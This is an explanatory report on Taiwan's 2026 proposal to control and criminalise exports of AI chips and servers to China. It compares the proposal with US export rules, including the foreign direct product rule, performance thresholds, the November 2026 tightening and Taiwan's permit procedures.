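# Taiwan's proposal to make AI chip exports to China a crime

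## What Taipei proposed in June 2026 and where it stood in December

Taiwan's government plans to place advanced AI chips, and the servers built around them, under export control for China. Exporters would need a permit to sell these goods to any buyer there, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges against people who shipped them without one. Bloomberg News reported the idea on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed much of it in October. On 6 December the Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA), which runs export controls, said it was still studying the expansion. Press reports of that statement mention no draft rule and no date for one to take effect.

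### AI chips, AI servers and export permits

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. The best known come from Nvidia, an American company that first designed its processors to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. AI developers now use these chips at scale because they can process huge amounts of data, according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News. An AI server is a data-centre computer that holds several AI chips.

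Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has made chips to other firms' designs since it was founded in 1987. Many of the companies that assemble the chips into servers are also Taiwanese, including Gigabyte and Asustek. The vast majority of the world's AI chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's June story, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). A Taiwanese rule would therefore apply close to where the goods are made.

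An export control requires government permission for certain sales abroad, usually because the goods have military uses. Taiwan's legal name for such goods is strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). The government can control sales by product, using a control list of goods, or by buyer, using an entity list of named companies and people, which the press usually calls a blacklist. In June 2025 Taiwan added two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, to the entity list, and Taiwanese firms have since needed government permission to do business with them (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). In 2026 AI servers were not under product control for China, so a Chinese company that was not on the entity list could buy one from Taiwan without a Taiwanese permit.

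Smugglers get around controls by diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Officials in Taipei tend to call this "illegal transshipment", because the goods often pass through a third country. In one case, on 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from the American server maker Super Micro, over servers with Nvidia's B300 processors. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, 74 servers reached China. Of these, 50 went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 went straight to China. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

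According to the prosecutors, Nvidia's sales of high-end servers go through a strict review, and company staff have to inspect the customer's premises when an order exceeds eight machines. Some of the defendants set up a company in Japan that helped to move the eight servers sent there. Some allegedly built fake websites and falsified information to get past the restrictions. No court had ruled on these charges when AP reported them, but they explain why the Taiwanese plan names servers alongside chips, since a rule on loose chips alone would not cover the servers that were allegedly shipped.

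### The report of 9 June

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials in Taipei were considering extending restrictions on AI chip sales from companies on the entity list to all customers in China. The sources described the idea as part of trade talks then under way with the United States. Such a rule would allow Taiwan for the first time to prosecute AI chip smuggling to China as a crime in its own right.

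Since 2022, the United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China unless the seller gets permission from the US government. Taiwan had no matching offence. Its officials could warn a seller that a deal might break American rules, but if the seller went ahead, prosecutors could only bring charges under some other Taiwanese law. Such charges can be harder to prove, and relying on them limits which cases prosecutors can bring. When Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents.

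Much was still undecided. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of the American approach and would probably restrict chips above a certain level of processing power, as Washington does. The same person said that Taipei had not fully decided how much of American policy to adopt, and that officials had to settle details before senior people on both sides could review and approve a deal. Only this unnamed source mentioned a performance threshold, and they gave no figure for it. The story also didn't include a list of products or a starting date.

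MOEA responded to the story the same evening, telling Bloomberg that Taiwan and the United States were continuing consultations on issues such as "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control". Taiwan's Central News Agency reported the same point within hours in *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴* (中央社, 2026), along with a general promise to strengthen the management of SHTC. According to *台灣對銷往中國AI晶片出口祭出新管制* (林, 2026), the ministry also told local reporters that the starting date was still under discussion, which suggests that some plan existed. By the end of the day, the ministry had confirmed that it was negotiating controls on advanced chips, but not that they would cover every Chinese buyer or carry a criminal penalty.

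Separately from the proposal, MOEA published an updated entity list that evening alongside its reply, as TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) reported. An entity list governs only dealings with the parties it names, so the update did not put AI chips under control for China as a whole. On 11 June, deputy economy minister Ho Chin-tsang went no further than the ministry had, speaking in ETtoday's *加嚴管制AI晶片出口中國* (2026) of continued talks with Washington about the illegal transshipment of chips and related products.

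### Kung before the legislature

The first sign of legal work came on 17 June, when the legislature's Economics Committee was reviewing MOEA's budget. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), complained that Taiwan controlled only 12 kinds of strategic goods for China, which included chipmaking equipment but not chips. Smuggling an advanced chip to China could bring a fine in Taiwan but no criminal penalty, according to 三立新聞網's *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！* (2026). Chung explained that Taiwanese firms used to send chips to China for assembly into products for the American market, so Taiwan had reason to keep chipmaking machinery out of China but little reason to stop the chips.

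Two accounts of Kung's reply differ in how much he promised. The Central News Agency (中央社) reported in *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026) that Kung said the ministry had already begun to amend the relevant laws and would move as fast as it could. But the matter also involved the national security agencies, the National Science and Technology Council and the finance ministry, and the government could settle it only after discussion among them. In the 三立 account, Kung defended the existing rules, which follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 states on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. He promised only to discuss changes with the cabinet and the security agencies. Both accounts are consistent with the ministry having started drafting but not yet having an agreed text.

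Two weeks later Kung sounded, if anything, more cautious. Chung raised the subject again on 1 July, contrasting the 12 categories for China with the list of more than ten thousand items that Taiwan applies to other restricted destinations. Kung answered that the international situation had changed and that the ministry would review the 12 categories again and add to them as circumstances required. But he said changes to the law involved the powers of several ministries and needed further study, according to 中央社's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026).

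Legislator Chung proposed amending the Foreign Trade Act, which authorises Taiwan's export controls, so that nobody could send specified chips, or products made with them, to China without permission. 三立新聞網's *半導體設備輸中管制不足* (2026) reported that Chung compared this to Taiwan's protection of endangered wildlife. The options under discussion were then for the ministry to add goods to its lists by official notice or for the legislature to write the control into the Act.

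### Kung's confirmation in October

Kung gave Bloomberg an interview on 12 October, published four days later and summarised in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報) as *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). He confirmed that Taiwan planned to put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list. Once the measure took effect, sending the restricted hardware to China would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the length of the sentence. Kung said that Taiwan's measures on some controlled items would in future correspond to American ones, because Taiwan had made many commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), which the two governments signed in February. He did not say when the measure would start.

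This turned two parts of the June story, the listing of the goods and the criminal liability, from rumour into stated policy. The scope is less certain. The October report again relied on people familiar with the matter for the claim that the restriction might extend from blacklisted companies to all relevant customers in China. Kung's words suggest the same, since a control list applies to a product whoever buys it, and the minister spoke of shipments to China without singling out any company. But Kung did not name a performance threshold or say whether some Chinese buyers could expect to receive permits. A permit requirement would be very different from a ban if the ministry often granted the permits.

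### November and December

The law had not changed by 2 November, when the Economics Committee held a public hearing on amending the Foreign Trade Act. DPP legislators, not the ministry, proposed the bill, according to 台灣大紀元's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制*. The public broadcaster's report on the hearing, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026), describes the gap in the controls much as Chung had in June. China was on Taiwan's list of restricted destinations, but only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. The controls did not cover integrated circuits or key materials for making them.

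The bill would add an Article 13-2 to control specified chips, materials, components and equipment. It would also raise prison terms and fines, make confiscation of illegal gains mandatory, and add a clause against evasion through third places. Speakers at the hearing disagreed over whether Taiwan needed a new article. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could close the gap in the list by issuing a broader official notice that created a separate list of high-tech goods for China. Others also thought the existing Article 13 was a sufficient basis, and that a notice would be more flexible because the ministry can revise it as products change. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research wanted a law that allowed a more urgent response to a fast-moving supply chain.

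MOEA did not announce a choice between the two routes. It confirmed that it was studying measures based on the ART commitments and its existing powers under the Foreign Trade Act, and that it meant to align Taiwan's export rules with American ones and enforce them effectively. On 4 November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry planned to align local regulations with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

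The ministry issued a statement on 6 December, again under pressure from events in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged to Congress that smugglers were moving the company's powerful chips abroad. On 4 December Nvidia said it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with American rules. Foreign media then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese suppliers, including Compal and Asustek, to pause shipments, and the ministry was responding to those reports, according to a summary on 鉅亨網's *晶片禁運* news page.

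The ministry said little about the proposal itself. It was studying supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods, based on the ART and the Foreign Trade Act, and was talking to the companies affected. The rest of the statement dealt with enforcement, which *經濟部：研議擴大高階晶片等出口管制配套作法*, a Central News Agency text in 三立新聞網, covers at more length. Taiwan was working with the United States on suspected diversion, several cases had reached judicial investigation, and the ministry had held 18 briefings during the year to remind companies of their duty to check customers. 陳 (2026), in *黃仁勳遭美國國會盯上！AI晶片走私中國惹國安疑慮 台灣擬擴大出口管制*, adds that the ministry wanted to weigh international rules and supply chain security against the practical needs of business. AFP noted the lack of detail about the expansion, and the ministry did not respond to its questions.

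The wording is close to what MOEA had said at the November hearing, but vaguer than what Kung had told Bloomberg in October. The repeated reference to existing powers under the Foreign Trade Act suggests that the ministry leaned towards an official notice, which would not have to wait for the legislature, though it did not say so. None of the December reports mentions a change in the law since the hearing. Assuming there was none, a Taiwanese company that sold an AI server to an unlisted buyer in China on 6 December might well have broken American law, but the export itself was still not a crime in Taiwan.

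## US controls on AI chips and how they reach goods in Taiwan

American law applies to such a sale through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), because the factories that make Nvidia's data-centre chips use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

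### From October 2022 to the present rules

BIS first controlled AI chips on 7 October 2022. The original rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS closed this loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old test with two simpler paragraphs that ignore connection speed. From 17 November 2023, BIS also required licences for chip sales outside China to companies headquartered there (Mondaq, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

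The Biden administration went much further in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that treated countries differently according to their tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. It was unclear, for example, whether Chinese AI companies could buy restricted chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. According to Quartz (2026), BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that a company based in China, or with a parent there, needs a licence wherever it takes delivery.

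Commerce officials had meanwhile drafted broader controls that would have made companies ask permission for virtually all AI chip exports, whatever the destination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The rule BIS issued in November 2026 is narrower, though it adds new licence requirements.

### The performance threshold

Most of the chips in question fall under an entry on the American control list called 3A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which the regulations define as

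TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chipmakers usually count this as two operations, which explains the factor of two. In practice, the score is the speed in the maker's data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Many chips run twice as fast on eight-bit numbers as on sixteen-bit ones, so they get the same score either way. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

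The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could stay under the TPP limit by making small, fast chips and having the customer use more of them.

Under the October 2023 figures, paragraph 3A090.a covers data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The January 2026 rule on sales to China amended other parts of the regulations, and BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no change to these numbers.

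Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. That is more than three times the 4,800 that would put it in 3A090.a.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the first range in 3A090.b. Dividing the TPP by the chip's silicon area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, which is too low for the second range. The H20 therefore falls outside 3A090.

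The published TPP and density limits did not cover the H20, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, citing the speed of the chip's memory and connections. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences. A Taiwanese rule that copied only the published limits would have let the H20 through during the months when Washington was blocking it. To copy American policy in full, Taiwan would also have to track the instructions that BIS sends to individual companies.

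### How the FDPR applies to a server in Taiwan

An H200 can leave a factory in Taiwan, go into a server there and travel to China without ever entering the United States. For example, a Taiwanese company might assemble a server with eight H200s and sell it to a buyer in Shanghai that is not on any entity list. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) still brings the chips under US law.

A foreign chip can fall under the EAR because of how it was made, and BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* give two ways this can happen. First, the chip can be the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as chip design software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using that technology or software. Second, the chip can come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product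 of listed American technology. Testing equipment counts, and so does a machine built outside the United States if it derives from the listed technology.

The FDPR can apply to a product that contains no American parts. *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) contrasts this with the older *de minimis* test, under which a foreign product normally falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The FDPR has no such threshold. A Taiwanese assembler could buy its casings, cables and power supplies from local firms and still be selling a product subject to US export controls because of how the chips were made.

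The part of the FDPR on advanced computing covers chips in 3A090 as well as computers and components in certain related entries, so the H200s are still a covered type of product now that they are inside a server.

This part of the FDPR also depends on where the goods are going. At first it applied only to goods bound for China and Macau. BIS widened it in 2023 to more countries and to Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world. BIS kept the worldwide scope when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

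The chip stays under American jurisdiction wherever it goes, but whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. BIS requires a licence for three groups of countries that it considers risky, including the group under a US arms embargo. China is in that group, so the server for Shanghai needs a licence.

The company that sends the goods is responsible for having the license. American law calls a shipment from one foreign country to another a reexport and gives the reexporter the same duty as an exporter in the United States. The Taiwanese seller would therefore have to make sure BIS had approved the sale before shipping the server. It may ask its supplier for a certificate stating that the goods could fall under the FDPR, but BIS does not consider the certificate alone a sufficient check.

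Whether the servers in the Keelung case needed a US export licence depended heavily on their route. The 16 that allegedly went straight to China needed one under any interpretation of the rules. The other 58 went first to Indonesia or Japan, where a sale to a genuine local company would not have needed a licence at the time. Sellers who knew that the servers would continue to China did need one, but investigators have to prove that knowledge. Since November, a sale to Indonesia usually requires a licence whatever the seller knows, while a sale to a Japanese company with no Chinese parent still does not require one in itself.

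### What Washington can do to a Taiwanese company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, allows a court to impose up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a deliberate violation. BIS can itself impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales of hard disk drives to Huawei. The sales were covered because the version of the FDPR aimed at Huawei applies to all types of product, not only AI chips.

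For a large Taiwanese server maker, losing its supply of Nvidia's chips would probably be worse than a fine. BIS can put a foreign company on the American entity list or temporarily prohibit exports to it, and either measure could cut off that supply. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, lists both as possible responses to evasion. In it, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system.

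These threats matter much less to a small trading company that exists for a few shipments and has no assets or customers in the United States. American agents cannot search its warehouse in Taiwan or arrest its director there, and the United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty. Unless the people involved travel to a country that will hand them over, the United States depends on Taiwanese authorities to act against them.

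### What Washington lets China buy

For most AI chips in 3A090, BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial, so a licence is possible but unlikely. The main exception dates from 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The government was to receive a 25% fee in return, according to the American law firm Pillsbury (2026).

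BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. BIS now judges applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. The B300, the processor in the Keelung servers, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 from its eight-bit speed alone and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

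To meet the conditions, the exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take up chip factory capacity needed for those customers. It must confirm that the chips are not for military use and describe how the buyer will screen people who use them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter also has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and several other countries.

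The US also limits the total computing power of each product that a company can ship to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped of that product to US customers. A chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, so the policy favours products that sell in the United States over versions made specially for China.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States before the shipment leaves. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States. For reexports, which include direct shipments from Taiwan, BIS kept the presumption of denial. A Taiwanese company that applied to send H200s directly to Shanghai should therefore expect a refusal, but the same chips could get a licence if they went through the United States for testing. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concluded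 that chips entering the United States for the tests would presumably be subject to a 25% tariff, the same rate as the fee that Trump had announced.

BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 additional licence applications a year. One licence can cover a large order, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many chips might go to China.

### The tightening of November 2026

The November rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule. It is already binding, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still revise it. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. The rule closes some of the ways Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. Two of its three main changes directly concern companies in Taiwan.

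The change that has attracted the most attention concerns rented computing power. AFP's report in Hürriyet Daily News describes a large grey market in which Chinese companies rent from data centres in third countries, often in Southeast Asia. The old rules made this hard to stop. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because no goods were transferred, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

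The new rule keeps most of that position but controls the chips inside the data centre. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. That corresponds to 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centres linked into one system count together. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS reviews these applications case by case.

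The second change is more likely to affect Taiwanese server makers. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Buyers owned by American companies are exempt as long as the seller files reports. A Taiwanese company that used to send servers to a Malaysian customer without a US licence now has to apply for one.

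The third change concerns companies that design chips and hire others to make them. It tightens a system that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set up for contract chipmakers, such as TSMC, and for the firms that package and test chips. A contract manufacturer may not know what a customer plans to do with a design, and a dishonest customer can describe an AI chip as something harmless. Under the 2025 system, the manufacturer has to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless it has specific grounds to think otherwise. One such ground is that the chip's designer is approved or authorised. In some cases the manufacturer could also rely on a trusted packaging firm's statement that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

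The November rule removes some of those alternatives for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, and it can do the same for designers whose parent company is headquartered in such a country. It makes it harder for TSMC to show that a chip designed by a Singaporean or Brazilian firm, for example, is not an AI chip, and if TSMC cannot show that, the chip needs a licence. In a February 2025 correction, the bureau stated that chips still under the presumption needed a licence for every destination (BIS 2025). A design house in Singapore that orders an advanced chip for a purpose unrelated to AI may therefore have to go through an approval process before TSMC can deliver it.

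### One shipment under two governments

Chuang reported that Taiwan's ministry plans to align its rules with the FDPR. Taipei does not need a rule like the FDPR to control a server in a Taiwanese port, because the server is already under Taiwanese law. "Alignment" probably means that Taipei would control roughly the same products and buyers as Washington. No report describes a plan to control servers that Taiwanese companies build in Mexico or elsewhere.

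The table compares the American rules in force in December 2026 with Taiwan's plan as its economy minister and the press have described it.

| Shipment | United States | Taiwan's plan |
|---|---|---|
| H200 or B300 server from Taiwan directly to an unlisted buyer in China | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Permit needed, crime to ship without one |
| The same server to Huawei | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Permit already needed since June 2025 |
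| H200 from Taiwan to an American laboratory, then to China | Licence needed for the export to China, case-by-case review | Unclear |
| Server from Taiwan to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Not clearly covered |

The plan would largely duplicate American law for the direct shipment in the first row. A Taiwanese exporter that follows the American rules already avoids such sales, and a second permit would mostly give it more paperwork. But the plan would also give Taiwanese authorities the power to act locally. Customs officers could hold a server at the port for lack of a permit, police could search the sender's premises for evidence of the same offence, and a local court could try the people involved. Prosecutors would not have to show that the sellers had forged a document or that American technology went into the chip. This would matter most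 for the small intermediaries that have little to fear from US authorities.

Taiwan's plan also appears narrower than the American rules in one respect. The American rules cover Chinese companies' operations abroad, while Kung and the Bloomberg reports described controls on shipments to China or to customers there. Unless Taiwan adds a rule based on where a company is headquartered, a server for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could need an American licence but not a Taiwanese one, even if both governments used the same performance threshold.

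The two systems could also conflict over a sale that Washington approves. Neither country's approval replaces the other's, so a company that falls under both laws has to satisfy the stricter one. If BIS made an exception and licensed a direct shipment of H200s from Taiwan to China, the seller could still commit a crime in Taiwan by sending them without a Taiwanese permit.

It is less clear how the plan would apply to H200s that go through an American laboratory, the only route for which BIS has relaxed its policy. These chips leave Taiwan for the United States, so the plan would not affect them if Taiwan's permits depend only on the next stop. If permits depend on the final buyer, the sale to China would also need Taiwan's approval, which Taiwan could refuse even though the US had already judged the sale acceptable. Kung's promise that Taiwanese measures would correspond to American ones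 suggests that the ministry would grant the permit, but it has not said how it would treat such sales.

Taiwan would have to update its list repeatedly to keep it matched to the American rules. In 2026 alone, BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January, clarified the position of Chinese subsidiaries in May and added five countries in November. If Taipei were slow to follow a relaxation, Taiwanese exporters could face prosecution at home for sales that Washington allowed. A delay in following a tightening would again leave Taiwanese prosecutors without an offence that matched the American one.

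## How Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act controls strategic goods

Taiwanese companies can export most goods without permission. Article 11 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) makes free trade the default and allows restrictions for reasons such as national defence or an international agreement. Under Article 13, exporters of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) need a permit and must declare truthfully who will use the goods and for what.

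Article 13 of the Act leaves it to the Ministry of Economic Affairs to announce which products are strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) and which destinations are "restricted regions". Exporters generally need a permit to ship SHTC to any destination, but the penalty for shipping without one depends on where the goods are going. Shipping to a restricted region without a permit is a crime under Article 27 and can lead to prison. For other destinations, Article 27-2 sets only administrative penalties, such as a fine or a suspension of the right to trade.

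### Goods, buyers and destinations

Most SHTC are on one of the ministry's control lists. The main one is the Export Control List for Dual Use Items and Technology, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry also has a list of ordinary military goods and special lists for a few destinations, such as Iran and Russia.

A product on none of these lists can still count as an SHTC because of its buyer or intended use. The ministry's notice *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022) applies this rule to any sale to a company on the entity list, and to deals with certain warning signs that the goods might help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. For example, the customer may refuse to say what the product is for, turn down routine installation and training, or name a freight company as the final recipient. The accounting firm EY's newsletter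 *安永稅務焦點* (2026) gives the example of a small bakery that orders a precision computer.

As of January 2026, EY listed Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and China as restricted regions. Only China's entry is limited to certain goods, which are 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. *Strategic High-tech Commodities*, in the International Energy Agency's policy database, lists them: lithography equipment, etchers, ion implanters, deposition equipment, rapid thermal processors, chemical mechanical polishers, electron microscopes, cleaning equipment, dryers, and three kinds of machine that coat, develop or strip the light-sensitive layer on a wafer.

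China is therefore a restricted region for etching machines but not for computers. A company that sends a listed computer abroad without a permit commits a crime if the destination is Iran, but risks an administrative penalty if it is China.

### Whether an AI server is on the list

In the earlier example, a Taiwanese company sells a server with eight H200s to an unlisted buyer in Shanghai. The company first has to find out whether the server is on the dual-use list. If unsure, it can ask the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state-backed laboratory that classifies products for the ministry.

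Taiwan models its list on the Wassenaar Arrangement and several other international agreements. The Wassenaar test for computers is older than the AI boom and differs from the American TPP. It uses adjusted peak performance (APP), counted in weighted teraflops:

APP = sum of (W × R) over the processors that work together

R is how many trillion operations per second a processor can perform on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which older supercomputers used, and 0.3 for other processors. Long numbers matter for precise scientific simulations, including those of weapons. AI models run well on numbers of 16, eight or even four bits, but the Wassenaar formula does not count operations on numbers that short.

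Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department generally leaves complete computers with common processors uncontrolled up to 70 weighted teraflops. Hong Kong's controls, like Taiwan's, follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Taiwan's limit is probably the same. An H200 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a server with eight of them scores 8 × 34 × 0.3 = 81.6, where 0.3 is the weighting. If Taiwan's limit is 70, the server exceeds it and already needs a Taiwanese permit for export to China.

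The eight B300s in a server, the processor in the Keelung case, together perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for a score of 3, or 9 with the higher weight. Nvidia gave that chip much less 64-bit hardware in order to speed up the short-number arithmetic that AI uses. The server's ordinary processors add far too little to reach 70. A B300 server therefore probably falls outside Taiwan's computer category, even though the B300 is more than twice as powerful as the H200 by the American measure.

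An unlisted Chinese buyer can therefore probably get the newest AI servers from Taiwan without a Taiwanese permit, as press reports usually say, but would probably need one for some older models. This estimate relies on published chip speeds and on a limit that Taiwan may have worded differently. Other entries on the list could also apply to a server, for example because of its encryption functions, and only a formal classification would settle whether a given machine needs a permit.

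### From the permit application to the port

Assuming the H200 server is on the list, the company applies for a permit from the Ministry of Economic Affairs' International Trade Administration. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require an application form, the papers for the sale, and an assurance about how the buyer will use the server. The assurance can be a certificate from the importing country's government or simply a written statement from the buyer.

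Article 17 of the regulations requires a company re-exporting imported strategic goods to also submit an approval from the country they came from, if that country requires one. Taiwanese officials could therefore ask to see an American licence for a server imported from the United States. The article is poorly suited to a server built in Taiwan around chips that TSMC made there, because American law may require a licence even though nobody imported the server.

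An official flow chart, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), shows how export permit applications are reviewed. An ordinary application takes three working days. If the buyer is on the entity list or a separate watch list, or officials have other doubts about it, the application goes to other agencies. The agency responsible for that type of product has ten working days to judge whether the declared use makes sense for the goods. Taiwanese offices abroad or other agencies have 15 working days to look into the buyer and the final user. The trade administration then combines their opinions with those of an American unit that helps with the checks.

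If the case is still disputed, the trade administration calls a meeting of several agencies, and the chart allows another ten working days for this. Cases that raise wider policy questions can go to a task force for 15 more. If all these steps followed one another, they would take 50 working days, or about ten weeks. But the Shanghai company is not on any list, and if its papers are in order, the application could pass as an ordinary case.

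A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can last two years if the exporter has shipped strategic goods to the same importer in a non-restricted area at least five times in the previous six months. China appears to count as a non-restricted area for computers, so a regular supplier of listed servers to one Chinese customer could in principle qualify. Companies with an approved internal system for checking exports can get a three-year permit for many countries and buyers. They also seem to need no permit for some sales to the United States and Japan, though the official English translation is unclear on this point.

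Exporters have to ship exactly what the permit describes. At the port, customs officers look for controlled goods that companies are sending without a permit. The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates other public bodies, describes this check in *監察院財政及經濟委員會調查報告結案情形一覽表* (2026). ITRI has classified controlled goods for about 20 years, and since February 2024 customs officers have been able to search a database of its past decisions. The officers asked for a better filter in November 2024 and got it in February 2025.

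The database helps officers when they know what is being shipped, but it is less useful if an exporter describes a server as a harmless product and nobody opens the crate. In the example, the company is honest about its server, and customs releases it once it matches the permit. If the company applied on paper, it has a month after the last shipment to report back and close the file. It must also keep its records for five years, during which officials can ask where the server ended up.

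### How the ministry changes the list

The ministry reviews its lists every year. On 17 November 2025 it published a draft that added 18 items, covering advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. An official told the Taipei Times (2025) that the aim was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction without imposing a blanket ban. Taiwan News reported that the trade administration said the annual updates follow allied countries' practices.

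One of the additions probably covers chips that work at temperatures near absolute zero, which engineers use alongside quantum computers, rather than AI chips. The Taipei Times' summary of the semiconductor group lists it as "complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor chips", but almost every modern processor is of this type, so the actual entry must be narrower. Similar entries in American and European rules cover the low-temperature chips, and other items in the group are also for low-temperature work, such as cooling systems and equipment for testing wafers in the cold.

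Companies had 60 days to comment, until about 16 January 2026. The ministry then had to consider their views and issue a final notice. The revision took effect on 11 February, according to *Chinese Taipei*, published by the trade-measures database Global Trade Alert. That was 86 days after the first draft.

The legislature did not have to vote, because Article 13 requires only that the ministry publish its announcement in the government gazette and on its website. If the ministry had published a draft for AI chips on 6 December 2026 and kept to the same timetable, the rule would have taken effect in early March 2027. Preparing a draft can take much longer, especially if the ministry has to agree on performance limits with Washington.

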